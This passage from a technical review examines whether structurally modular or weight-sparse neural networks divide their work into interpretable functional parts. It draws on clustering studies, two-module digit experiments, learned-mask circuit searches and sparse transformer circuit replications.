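- **Class range.** They subtracted the smallest drop for any image class from the largest. A wide range would suggest that the group specialises in certain classes.
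- **Visualisation score.** They searched for an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible. A high score suggests that its neurons respond to related features.

They summarised each test in two ways. The Fisher statistic depends on how each cluster ranks against its 19 random counterparts. It averages 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups, and rises when unusually many clusters rank near the top. The effect measure is the average of $2x/(x + \mu)$, where $x$ is a cluster's result and $\mu$ is the average result of its random counterparts. Values above 1 mean that the clusters tend to have higher results than their random counterparts. The table shows results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network.

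| Network and data | Fisher statistic, accuracy drop | Effect, accuracy drop | Effect, class range | Effect, visualisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

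All five Fisher statistics in the table are significantly above 0.98, but only two of the effects on accuracy are above 1. The two measures can disagree because a few very important clusters raise the Fisher statistic a lot. Suppose 40% of clusters were more important than all 19 of their random counterparts and the other 60% were less important than all of them. The Fisher statistic would still be about 1.49, close to the figure for VGG on CIFAR-10.

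An effect measure below 1 does not necessarily mean that the clusters matter less on average than random groups. If half the clusters had no effect when disabled and the other half had twice the random average, the mean would equal the random average, but the effect measure would be 0.67. This is because an unusually important cluster raises the measure less than an unimportant one lowers it. The safest reading is that clustering finds some unusually important groups, while the typical cluster may be no more important than a random group.

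The class results are clearer, and mostly negative. In VGG-16, disabling a cluster harmed the classes more evenly than disabling a random group did, so the clusters were not detectors for particular classes. In the visualisation test, across all the ways of clustering, the clusters scored significantly better than random groups in most cases, but the effects were usually small. For clusters based on weights, the largest effect was 1.10.

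The Fisher statistics showed no clear overall advantage for clusters based on activity over those based on weights. The main exception was VGG on CIFAR-10, where the visualisation effects were 1.33 and 1.38 for activity but 0.87 and 1.01 for weights. That network was trained with dropout, which encourages several neurons to carry the same information. Activity-based clustering would group these neurons together, and a single image would excite them all. Redundancy may therefore explain part of this result, although Hod and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain all of their results.

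Hod and colleagues recommend using their method to screen a network for groups worth studying. The method can't identify what a group does or how groups work together. Answering those questions still takes experiments like those on the grid agents, where disabling a module affected movement in a particular direction.

Golechha and colleagues trained networks to form separate clusters. In a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way, single clusters could recognise certain classes almost unaided. But clusters also specialised in classes in networks that weren't trained to separate them, and the researchers conclude that the separation did not make clusters more specialised.

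### One function, many scores

Rescaling ReLU neurons, which nearly tripled Q in the six-neuron example, also distorts isolation. For example, a ReLU neuron $h$ might have one input and one output inside its module and one output outside, each with a weight of 1. Two-thirds of the weight is inside the module, so the isolation of these connections is 2/3. Multiplying the incoming weight and any bias by 10 and dividing both outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. But the weight inside becomes 10 + 0.1 = 10.1 and the total becomes 10.2, so isolation rises to about 0.99.

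If the incoming weight is multiplied by $c$ and the outgoing weights are divided by $c$, isolation is

$$I = \frac{c + 1/c}{c + 2/c} = \frac{c^2 + 1}{c^2 + 2}$$

It can therefore take any value between 0.5 and 1. The outside neuron receives the same signal throughout.

This exact symmetry needs an activation function like ReLU, for which ten times the input gives ten times the output. With tanh, whose output never exceeds 1, rescaling the weights this way generally changes the function the network computes.

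Many networks are trained with a penalty on their weights, which favours a particular scale and so stops the isolation score from varying freely. The score then depends on the penalty as well as on the function. An L1 penalty on neuron $h$ is smallest when $c + 2/c$ is smallest, at $c = \sqrt{2}$, which gives an isolation of 0.75. An L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, is smallest when $c^2 = \sqrt{2}$, which gives 0.71.

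Filan and colleagues correct for scale only when they train networks to be clusterable, and cluster ordinary networks without the correction. This is less risky because ordinary training doesn't reward a low n-cut, but the scales could still differ between neurons for other reasons. Shuffling doesn't solve the problem, because it breaks up any pattern in the scales along with everything else. A direct check would be to give every hidden neuron in an ordinary network the same incoming scale and cluster the network again.

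### Thresholds, signs and silent neurons

Some graph methods need a list of which neurons are connected, but not how strongly. In a fully connected network, that list is useless unless the researcher first discards the weak connections. Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, therefore removed weights below 0.1 from a network of about 1.6 million connections that had learned to model images of handwritten digits. They report that their main results held for four other thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2.

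Checking several thresholds is good practice, but any threshold applies to each connection separately. Ten weights of 0.09 can together deliver a signal of 0.9, yet a threshold of 0.1 removes them all and keeps a single weight of 0.11. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can also remove a connection from the graph without changing its effect, as when the neuron's outgoing weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while its incoming weights grow tenfold.

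A statistical cutoff can have a similar effect. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes very small networks using structures that extend graphs to groups of three or more neurons, and uses a statistical test to decide which groups to include. The method of correcting for multiple tests changed the result for trained networks in five of eight sets of inputs, but did not change it for hand-built networks. In one of the five, the whole difference came from six edges that all involved the same neuron. Stable results on hand-built networks are therefore a poor guide to how stable the method will be on trained ones.

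A weight graph that ignores signs can show a strong pathway where the connections cancel out. Suppose an input feeds two identical ReLU neurons, which feed the same output with weights of +1 and −1. The graph has two strong routes from the input to the output, but the input has no effect on the output.

Testolin and colleagues kept the signs of the connection weights and found patterns that absolute values would hide. They grouped neurons by the visual feature each one responds to, then compared how many positive and negative connections each group had. In the first hidden layer, groups with more positive connections also tended to have more negative ones (a correlation of 0.59). In the third, the correlation was strongly negative (−0.93). Training on digits shifted the weights towards negative values, but training on photographs of natural scenes did not.

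They also found many "dead units" in the third layer, neurons that all ended up with exactly the same response pattern. The weights at each of these neurons added up to between about −8 and −10, so their absolute values must add up to at least 8. Such neurons look well connected in a weight graph, and a clustering algorithm would have to assign them to a cluster. Filan and colleagues leave out unconnected neurons, but this would not remove dead units like these, because finding them requires examining the neurons' responses.

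## Two-part networks as a test of whether divided wiring divides the work

Filan and colleagues could only study the clusters that ordinary training produced. A more direct test is to divide a network before training and then check whether the work divides in the same place. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) reports this test on small networks made of two halves, with the exact number of connections between them set in advance.

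### A task that needs one bit of cooperation

Each network receives images of two handwritten digits. The correct answer is one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. In the basic design, each half of the network receives one image and has its own output neurons, and the network's answer comes from the half with the highest output value.

The task divides almost perfectly. Each half can recognise its own digit without help. To determine whether that digit is the answer, the only other information it needs is whether the other digit is odd or even.

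Each half is a recurrent network of 25 densely connected neurons, so there are 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections in each direction between the halves. If a fraction $p$ of them exist, modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

| Cross-connections in each direction | Share of all connections inside the halves | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.498 |
| 6 | 99.0% | 0.490 |
| 62 | 91.0% | 0.410 |
| 625 | 50.0% | 0 |

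This version of Q counts connections and ignores their weights, so it stays the same even if training makes a few cross-connections very strong.

### Three measures of specialisation

Béna and Goodman measured what each half does in three ways, none of which uses the wiring:

- **Retraining.** They froze the network and trained a new classifier to read each digit from one half's activity. A specialised half should reveal its own digit and not the other.
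- **Ablation.** They trained a new readout to identify both digits from both halves, then disabled one half. Accuracy should fall for only one of the digits.
- **Correlation.** They kept one digit the same, varied the other, and checked how similar a half's activity remained. A specialised half should change little when only the other half's digit changes.

The first version of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) used a test with learned weight masks, explained below, instead of the ablation test.

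Each measure gives a score from 0 to 1. Suppose the new classifier reads each half's own digit with 95% accuracy and the other digit with 15%, where guessing would give 10%. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, these become 0.94 and 0.06, and the specialisation score is the difference, 0.89. If extra cross-connections raise the 15% to 70%, the score falls to 0.28, even though the classifier still reads each half's own digit with 95% accuracy.

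As this example shows, the score depends on where the network holds information about the digits, so a half that receives the other digit's identity but never uses it would still count as less specialised. Even the ablation test has this limit, because it relies on a newly trained readout rather than the network's own answer.

### Even a few connections blur the division

All three measures found only weak specialisation in networks with Q above 0.4, well past the 0.3 that Newman takes as a sign of a good division. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. The rise looks sharp partly because Q is least sensitive in this range, where cutting the cross-connections from 62 to 1 raises it by less than 0.09. The relationship was clearer when Béna and Goodman plotted specialisation against the number of connections on a logarithmic scale.

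The most specialised networks were also bad at the task. Béna and Goodman report accuracy of only about 60% with the sparsest wiring. Two halves that recognised their digits perfectly but guessed which one to report would already be right 55% of the time, because the digits match in a tenth of cases and a guess is right in half of the others. So the strong specialisation mostly reflects halves working separately, with little cooperation. Sharing one bit would have been enough in principle, but the networks did not learn a good way to send it through so few connections.

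The halves can also do different jobs and still get low scores. As the number of cross-connections grew, one half increasingly made all the decisions while the other supplied context. The deciding half needs information about both digits, so it gets a low specialisation score. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is arguably a form of specialisation that their measures miss. A researcher who tests only whether each half handles one digit could overlook this division between deciding and supplying context.

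### Correlated inputs, scarce neurons and time

Béna and Goodman then varied the task and the network to find out when specialisation appears. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because either digit then revealed the other. It was stronger when the halves received letters from two separate sets, so learning to read one set helped less with the other.

When each half received its own image, specialisation depended mainly on the number of cross-connections, because only they could give a half information about the other digit. When both halves received both images, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on the number of neurons in each half. The halves then specialised only when each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. A shared output and a narrow layer of five neurons before the output also increased specialisation.

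A half's role can change while the network is processing a single pair of images. With many cross-connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate. It then stayed level with clear, constant images but kept falling with noisy ones, because each step brought new information worth sharing. In another test, the digits appeared at different times. While only one was visible, both halves represented it. When the second appeared, each half specialised in its own digit, but this specialisation then faded.

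These results may explain why the paper's stated conclusion changed. The first version was titled *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. By 2023, the abstract stated that structural modularity was insufficient to guarantee specialisation "except at extreme levels". The published abstract drops that exception and states that structural modularity does not in general guarantee specialisation. It adds that specialisation needs separable inputs, tends to appear under tight resource limits, and changes over time. The original finding still holds for halves with separate inputs, but the exception was too broad because having few cross-connections produces much less specialisation when both halves receive all the inputs.

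*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It analyses how simple linear modules learn tasks with a known structure, and shows that an architecture that guarantees its modules can be combined doesn't guarantee that each will specialise.

### Searching for the weights that do one job

All three measures treat the two halves as the candidate modules, so they can't find a division that runs across both halves. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, start from a function instead and search the whole network for the weights that perform it. They look for weights because two functions can pass through the same neuron and still use different connections. Their method works as follows:

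1. Train a network on the full task, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose one part of the task, such as addition.
3. Give each weight $w_i$ an adjustable number $l_i$. The probability of keeping the weight is $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9.
4. Use these probabilities to draw a mask of zeros and ones, multiply the weights by it, and measure the error on the chosen part.
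5. Adjust the $l_i$ to reduce that error plus a penalty, $\alpha\sum_i l_i$. The penalty lowers every probability, so a weight tends to survive only if the chosen part needs it.
6. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

Step 5 has a technical problem, because a choice between 0 and 1 has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Csordás and colleagues therefore compute a smooth value first:

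$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how close $s_i$ usually is to 0 or 1. The network runs with $s_i$ rounded to 0 or 1, but the updates use the slope of the unrounded value. Rounding prevents the mask from rescaling the weights by fractions, which could create a function that the network never learned.

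The search for a binary mask may find weights that can do a task even if the full network does it another way. Csordás and colleagues therefore also invert the mask, which removes the selected weights and keeps the rest. If the selected weights are needed for addition and nothing else, the remaining network should fail at addition but still multiply.

### Separate, but learned twice

Csordás and colleagues looked for two properties of a good modular design. A network should use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights whenever it performs the same function.

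They found some evidence of the first property. In networks told to either add or multiply, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. When only the addition weights remained, an ordinary feedforward network tended to add even when told to multiply. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests its two operations were more entangled.

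To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output neurons for each. Both sums use the same operation, so one adder could compute both. The table shows accuracy after removing the weights that the mask selected for one of the sums. Before removal, every network had essentially perfect accuracy.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on first sum | Accuracy on second sum |
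|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | First sum's | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Second sum's | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | First sum's | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Second sum's | 99% | 2% |

This is a clear double dissociation, but as with the grid agents, the abilities the networks kept are more informative than the ones they lost. They could still compute each sum without the hidden weights used for the other, so they had learned addition twice.

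The same thing happened when Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit tasks that differed only in how they scrambled the pixels. The network learned each task using mostly unused weights until few were left, even though a new first layer for each task could have undone the scrambling and let the network reuse all the later layers.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is rare because the network must first bring different inputs to the same place in the same form. Ordinary weights both move information and transform it, so it is easier for training to produce a second adder than to route new numbers to the first. Two separate modules may therefore be two copies of one function. Their separation is better evidence of where the inputs and outputs are than of how many kinds of computation the network performs.

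Learned masks also revealed divisions in image classifiers. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on CIFAR-10 with one class removed, so that weights used only for that class would drop out. Accuracy on the missing class fell sharply, while other classes lost little. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues found that clusters in the wiring of image classifiers were usually not specific to classes. The networks and tests differ, but the results suggest that class-specific weights can exist without forming a visible cluster.

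### Five tasks under a sparsity penalty

Sparse training might encourage specialisation without built-in division. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from the same two binary numbers. They silenced one weight at a time and recorded how much each of the five outputs changed. For each output, they then kept only the roughly one quarter of weights in each layer that affected it most and tested the resulting network.

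The remaining subnetworks did well on their own rule and worse on the others. Shi and colleagues treat this as evidence of functional modules, but the drop on other rules would happen in any network of this design. Each rule has its own output neurons, and a weight leading to one rule's outputs can't affect another rule. Selecting a subnetwork for addition therefore removes every output weight for the other four rules, even if all five rules share the same hidden layers.

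Their measurements of the hidden layers are better evidence. They calculated a score that is high when each important weight mainly affects one rule. In the third hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak L1 penalty and 0.88 with a stronger one. The first layer remained much less specialised, as expected if all the rules begin with the same processing of $a$ and $b$. L1 also produced more specialised deep layers than L2, which shrinks weights but rarely removes them. Each condition had 30 training runs.

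The score measures function because it reflects each weight's effect on the answers. The experiment shows that a sparsity penalty can promote specialisation. But Shi and colleagues did not look for clusters in the wiring, so the experiment does not show whether a drawing of the network would reveal that specialisation.

They also tested whether the parts could work in a new arrangement. They converted the addition subnetwork's answer back to binary and passed it with $a$ to the multiplication subnetwork, which gives $a(a+b)$. With the two strongest penalties they show, the combination matched or beat the full network's accuracy on that rule without retraining. The subnetworks from training without a penalty could also be combined, though they were much larger. This fits Csordás and colleagues' explanation, because the parts were reusable once a person routed data between them.

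### Groups that compete for images

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun compared clustered wiring directly with a method that controls activity. They divided a hidden layer of an image classifier into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stays active. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\left[\,\overline{H(q(x))} - H(\bar{q})\,\right]$$

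where $q(x)$ gives each group's share of the preference for image $x$, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when the shares are even. The first term in the brackets is small when each image clearly favours one group. The second is large when the images as a whole use all the groups equally. Neither term uses the image labels.

For comparison, they trained a plain network and one with the method of Golechha and colleagues, which concentrates weights inside groups. The table shows results for the second of three hidden layers on 100 classes of photographs. Mutual information measures how much information the most active group gives about the image's class, and can't exceed 1.39 with four groups. For the last three columns, they assigned each class to the group that was most often the most active for it, then disabled each group. The drops in accuracy are in percentage points.

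| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information | Drop, group's own classes | Drop, other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.8% | 0.04 | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.05 | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competing groups | 57.8% | 0.65 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

Measured by mutual information, competition produced far more specialisation than clustered wiring did, with almost no loss of accuracy. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs, also shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

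The ablation results are much weaker. Disabling a competing group was hardly more selective than disabling a group in the plain network, and the network with clustered weights had the largest difference. Only one competing group is active at a time, so disabling a group can harm only the images that use it. The drop of 11.4 points on other classes therefore means many of their images used that group too.

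Rossigneux and Haroun note that most of the classes belonged to a few groups in the clustered network, while competition spread them evenly. That is an advantage, but it doesn't account for the plain network's similar result. Competition did better in the third hidden layer, where its difference was 18.2 points, compared with 13.9 for clustered weights and 6.8 for the plain network. The case for competition is therefore good in one layer and weak in the other, and a large rise in mutual information does not by itself show that the network depends on its groups in a more specialised way.

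Another comparison showed that groups can develop preferences without learning to work well alone. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a network with the same competitive incentives but left all the groups active. The groups still came to prefer certain classes, but accuracy fell when the researchers later kept only the strongest group for each image, because groups that had always worked together had come to rely on each other.

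### When the work follows the wiring

These experiments gave different results because the networks had different amounts to gain from sharing. The two halves of Béna and Goodman's networks mixed their work with only a few dozen connections between them, while the networks of Csordás and colleagues kept two sums apart without any barrier. Neither sum depends on the other, and sharing an adder would require difficult routing. In the digit task, each half requires a fact from the other, and once a connection exists, the network can use it to send more than that fact without penalty.

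The amount of separation also has to be judged against how much information the halves must exchange to do the task. Sixty-two connections are only a tenth of those possible, but they can carry much more than one bit, so a Q of 0.41 is less restrictive than it sounds. Limiting the size of each half works in a similar way, since a half with spare neurons can learn both digits and a very small one can't. An L1 penalty discourages every connection, which may be why it promoted specialisation in the deeper layers of Shi and colleagues' networks.

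The task must also have parts that a network can use separately. Specialisation disappeared when the digits were correlated, because there was little left to divide. Similarly, the first layers of Shi and colleagues' networks stayed mixed because all five rules begin with the same inputs. Rossigneux and Haroun likewise found that accuracy fell more when they forced a choice between groups in the first hidden layer than in later ones.

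### What this predicts for agents

All of these networks learned from examples with known answers, so their results offer predictions about agents rather than evidence. The grid agents with one module per axis had nearly ideal conditions, and their modules should separate for much the same reason the two sums did.

Avoiding a moving ball is closer to the digit task, because the horizontal module needs one bit about the vertical axis, namely whether the ball is in the agent's row. If the modules learn to pass only that bit, the label "horizontal module" remains accurate. But if they have a few dozen connections between them, the horizontal module may come to represent vertical positions as well, even though a drawing of the network still shows two separate groups. One module might also take over the decision, using information from the other, and then neither axis label would describe how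 the work is divided.

An agent's situation can also create correlations the designer did not plan, such as the one between the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. The digit experiments suggest that training would then do little to make a network keep one module for the ball and another for the paddle.

For agents with recurrent networks, the timing of the test also matters. A module might represent only its own axis when a ball first appears and both axes a few steps later. Researchers could check this by training a classifier to predict vertical positions from the horizontal module at each step. They would still have to move the balls up and down to learn whether the agent uses that information when it chooses between left and right.

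## Sparse language and vision models, and whether their circuits are simpler

Most of the networks described so far are small, and many of them learned tasks whose parts the researchers knew in advance. The largest tests of whether sparse weights make a computation easier to read use transformers, the networks behind current language models and many vision models. The transformers tested mostly have tens or hundreds of millions of possible connections. They aren't agents, but the question is still whether a simpler weight graph comes with a simpler way of reaching a decision. Language models trained with sparse weights do seem to have smaller circuits, but vision models that became sparse only after training do not.

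### Training with one weight in a thousand

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons, processes each token separately. The attention heads and MLPs read from and write to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token. Each position in the list is called a channel.

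In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough to be kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero.

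Dense models are hard to interpret partly because they can spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts, which researchers call superposition. Spreading a concept takes many connections, so strictly limiting connections should discourage it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes this approach as a bet that a network with more neurons, but only a few dozen connections each, will be less tangled.

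Gao and colleagues found that, for a network of a given size, fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the network wider without adding nonzero weights led to smaller circuits and better predictions.

### How to extract a circuit

To measure how tangled the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

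The search uses learned masks, like that of Csordás and colleagues, but it switches off nodes instead of weights and adds a penalty for every node kept. The usual target was an error of 0.15, which means giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which fixes each node outside the circuit at its average activity over the training text. The drawback is that a circuit of a dozen nodes still receives constant signals from thousands of others that don't appear in the drawing.

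Gao and colleagues also considered activation patching between paired examples. They found that it gave good scores more easily but left out parts of circuits. For example, in one task the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both examples in a pair use the same variable name, so patching never changes the name and can't reveal the nodes that copy it.

### The circuit that closes a string

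In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for double marks. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The first MLP turns the opening mark into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it gives the type.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head looks for the opening mark. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token and attends where they match. Here the query is almost constant and the key is the detector signal, so the head attends to the quotation mark.
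3. The head copies the type signal from that token to the current one.
4. A positive signal makes a double mark more likely, and a negative signal makes a single mark more likely.

This explanation is far more complete than a label such as "horizontal module", because it states what each part computes and how the parts combine. Gao and colleagues also tested one of its simplifications, that the query is constant. When they replaced the query with a constant throughout the training text, the prediction error rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The simplification is therefore a good approximation, though it leaves out about a sixth of the query's effect.

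The four main components of the circuit (two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other edges may matter for different text. Some of the nodes, but not all, had the same meaning throughout the training text.

### Smaller circuits, and a failure they predicted

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same prediction error on the training text. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The circuits were also necessary, since performance on a task collapsed when the researchers ablated only its circuit.

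The most convincing evidence came from a circuit that closes lists. The model has to write one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would classify a long nested list as flat, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it classify a flat list as nested. Both errors occurred, and the first also occurred in the complete, unpruned model and in dense models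 of similar ability.

This is better evidence than either ablation test, because the researchers used the circuit diagram to predict a specific mistake on inputs they had not used to find the circuit, and the full network made that mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of the same ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

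They also chose the three circuits they explained by hand because those looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified drawing have another 1,217. The researchers could only partly explain the circuit that tracks a variable's type.

### A small circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication using models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and many looked readable. But several checks showed that a circuit can do its task without matching what the full model does.

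One of the tasks was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The researcher replaced it with a nonsense version, in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A model trained on ordinary stories would not be expected to contain a mechanism for this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder to fit than the real one, which needed about 10 nodes, but its circuit was still small.

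This is possible because the search chooses among a huge number of combinations of nodes to switch off. Switching off a node changes the signals that reach later nodes, so some combinations can make the existing parts compute a new function. A small circuit with a low error may therefore be partly a product of the search.

The replication found the same problem in circuits for sensible tasks:

- **A missing step.** In the full model, an attention head looked back at the name. In the circuit for choosing "he" or "she", the same head attended to every token equally, and the circuit worked only because the signals it kept were strong on names and weak elsewhere.
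- **A changed role.** One node separated questions from statements in the circuit, but its activity in the full model did not.
- **A different rule.** In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target error. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model gave it 81% on average.

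Part of the explanation is a normalisation step in transformers, often LayerNorm, that rescales activity to a standard size. If one node contributes 1 unit to a signal of size 10, its share after normalisation is 0.1. If pruning shrinks the signal to size 2, the same node's share becomes 0.5, so a few nodes can have the same effect as many. When the researcher kept the full model's scale during the search, the circuits grew much larger. They also generalised better to people of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one, so rescaling is not the whole problem.

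Unlike the original, the replication used zero ablation, which sets removed nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, although it needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The results therefore don't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. Gao and colleagues also checked the string circuit by hand, and the bracket circuit predicted errors in the full model. But they didn't explain most of the 20 circuits behind the 16-fold figure this way.

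The researcher concluded that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. One possible remedy is causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It requires that the circuit still work when an "irrelevant" node is given any value it has on other text, not just its average, and that node values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass.

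### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight from the full model, found the places in a large body of text where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe those places with a short program. For one weight in OpenAI's code model, the program only checked whether the current token was "import" or "from".

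To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description applied. The recovery $R$ is the share of the damage that this repairs. They then restored the weight only where the description did not apply, which repairs a share $V$. The score is

$$\min(R,\ 1 - V)$$

For the "import" weight, $R$ was 100% and $V$ was 0%, so the score was 1. A description passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions passed on the text used to write them, on new text, and reliably over ten more samples of new text. The story models come from the replication, and Pythia-70m is an ordinary small language model.

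| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models widens as the test gets stricter, which suggests that many descriptions of dense weights fit only the text used to write them. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

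The two story models have the same architecture, but about 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero. Out of every 1,000 possible weights, the dense model uses all 1,000, and roughly 15 of them have a reliable description. The sparse model uses about 20, and roughly 2 of them have a reliable description. The sparse model therefore leaves far less for a reader to explain, but most of its remaining weights still have no short description.

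This kind of description tells us when a weight matters but not what it does. The programs also mostly check the current token and its immediate neighbours, so they would miss a weight that matters only inside an unfinished string. But because the test uses the complete model, it can't create a mechanism by removing thousands of other nodes. Its evidence for sparse training therefore doesn't depend on the disputed pruning method.

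### Do dense models use the same circuits?

Sparse models would be more useful if their circuits also explained dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activity into a dense model's activity and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single, and translating that change into the dense model made it much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model holds the same information in a form that the map can be used to change, but they don't show that the dense model processes the information in the same steps.

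Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that even how much two circuits overlap can depend on a detail of the method. They trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, first from examples and then with reinforcement learning. They listed the ten most important attention heads in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights at zero, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.67, equivalent to sharing eight heads out of ten.

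But many heads had the same score, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. This filled both lists with the same heads, so the first figure made it look as if the two models shared a circuit. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, less than one shared head on average. A comparison of groups of connections gave 0.16, almost the same as a random baseline.

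Sheng and Fu also examined how these models combine rules. To prove "(p and q) or r", for example, a model must use one rule for "and" and another for "or". They extracted a circuit for the combined task and one for each separate rule, then ablated the nodes that appeared only in the combined circuit. In the sparse model after reinforcement learning, this lowered accuracy on every combined task, from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

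The extra nodes clearly matter for combining rules, but this is only half of a double dissociation, and the combined tasks are also harder.

### Small circuits without sparse wiring

A circuit can be small without sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active at once. Each MLP in their five-layer language model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can send a signal for each token. They had a language model describe neurons and then predict when each would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61% for those of a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

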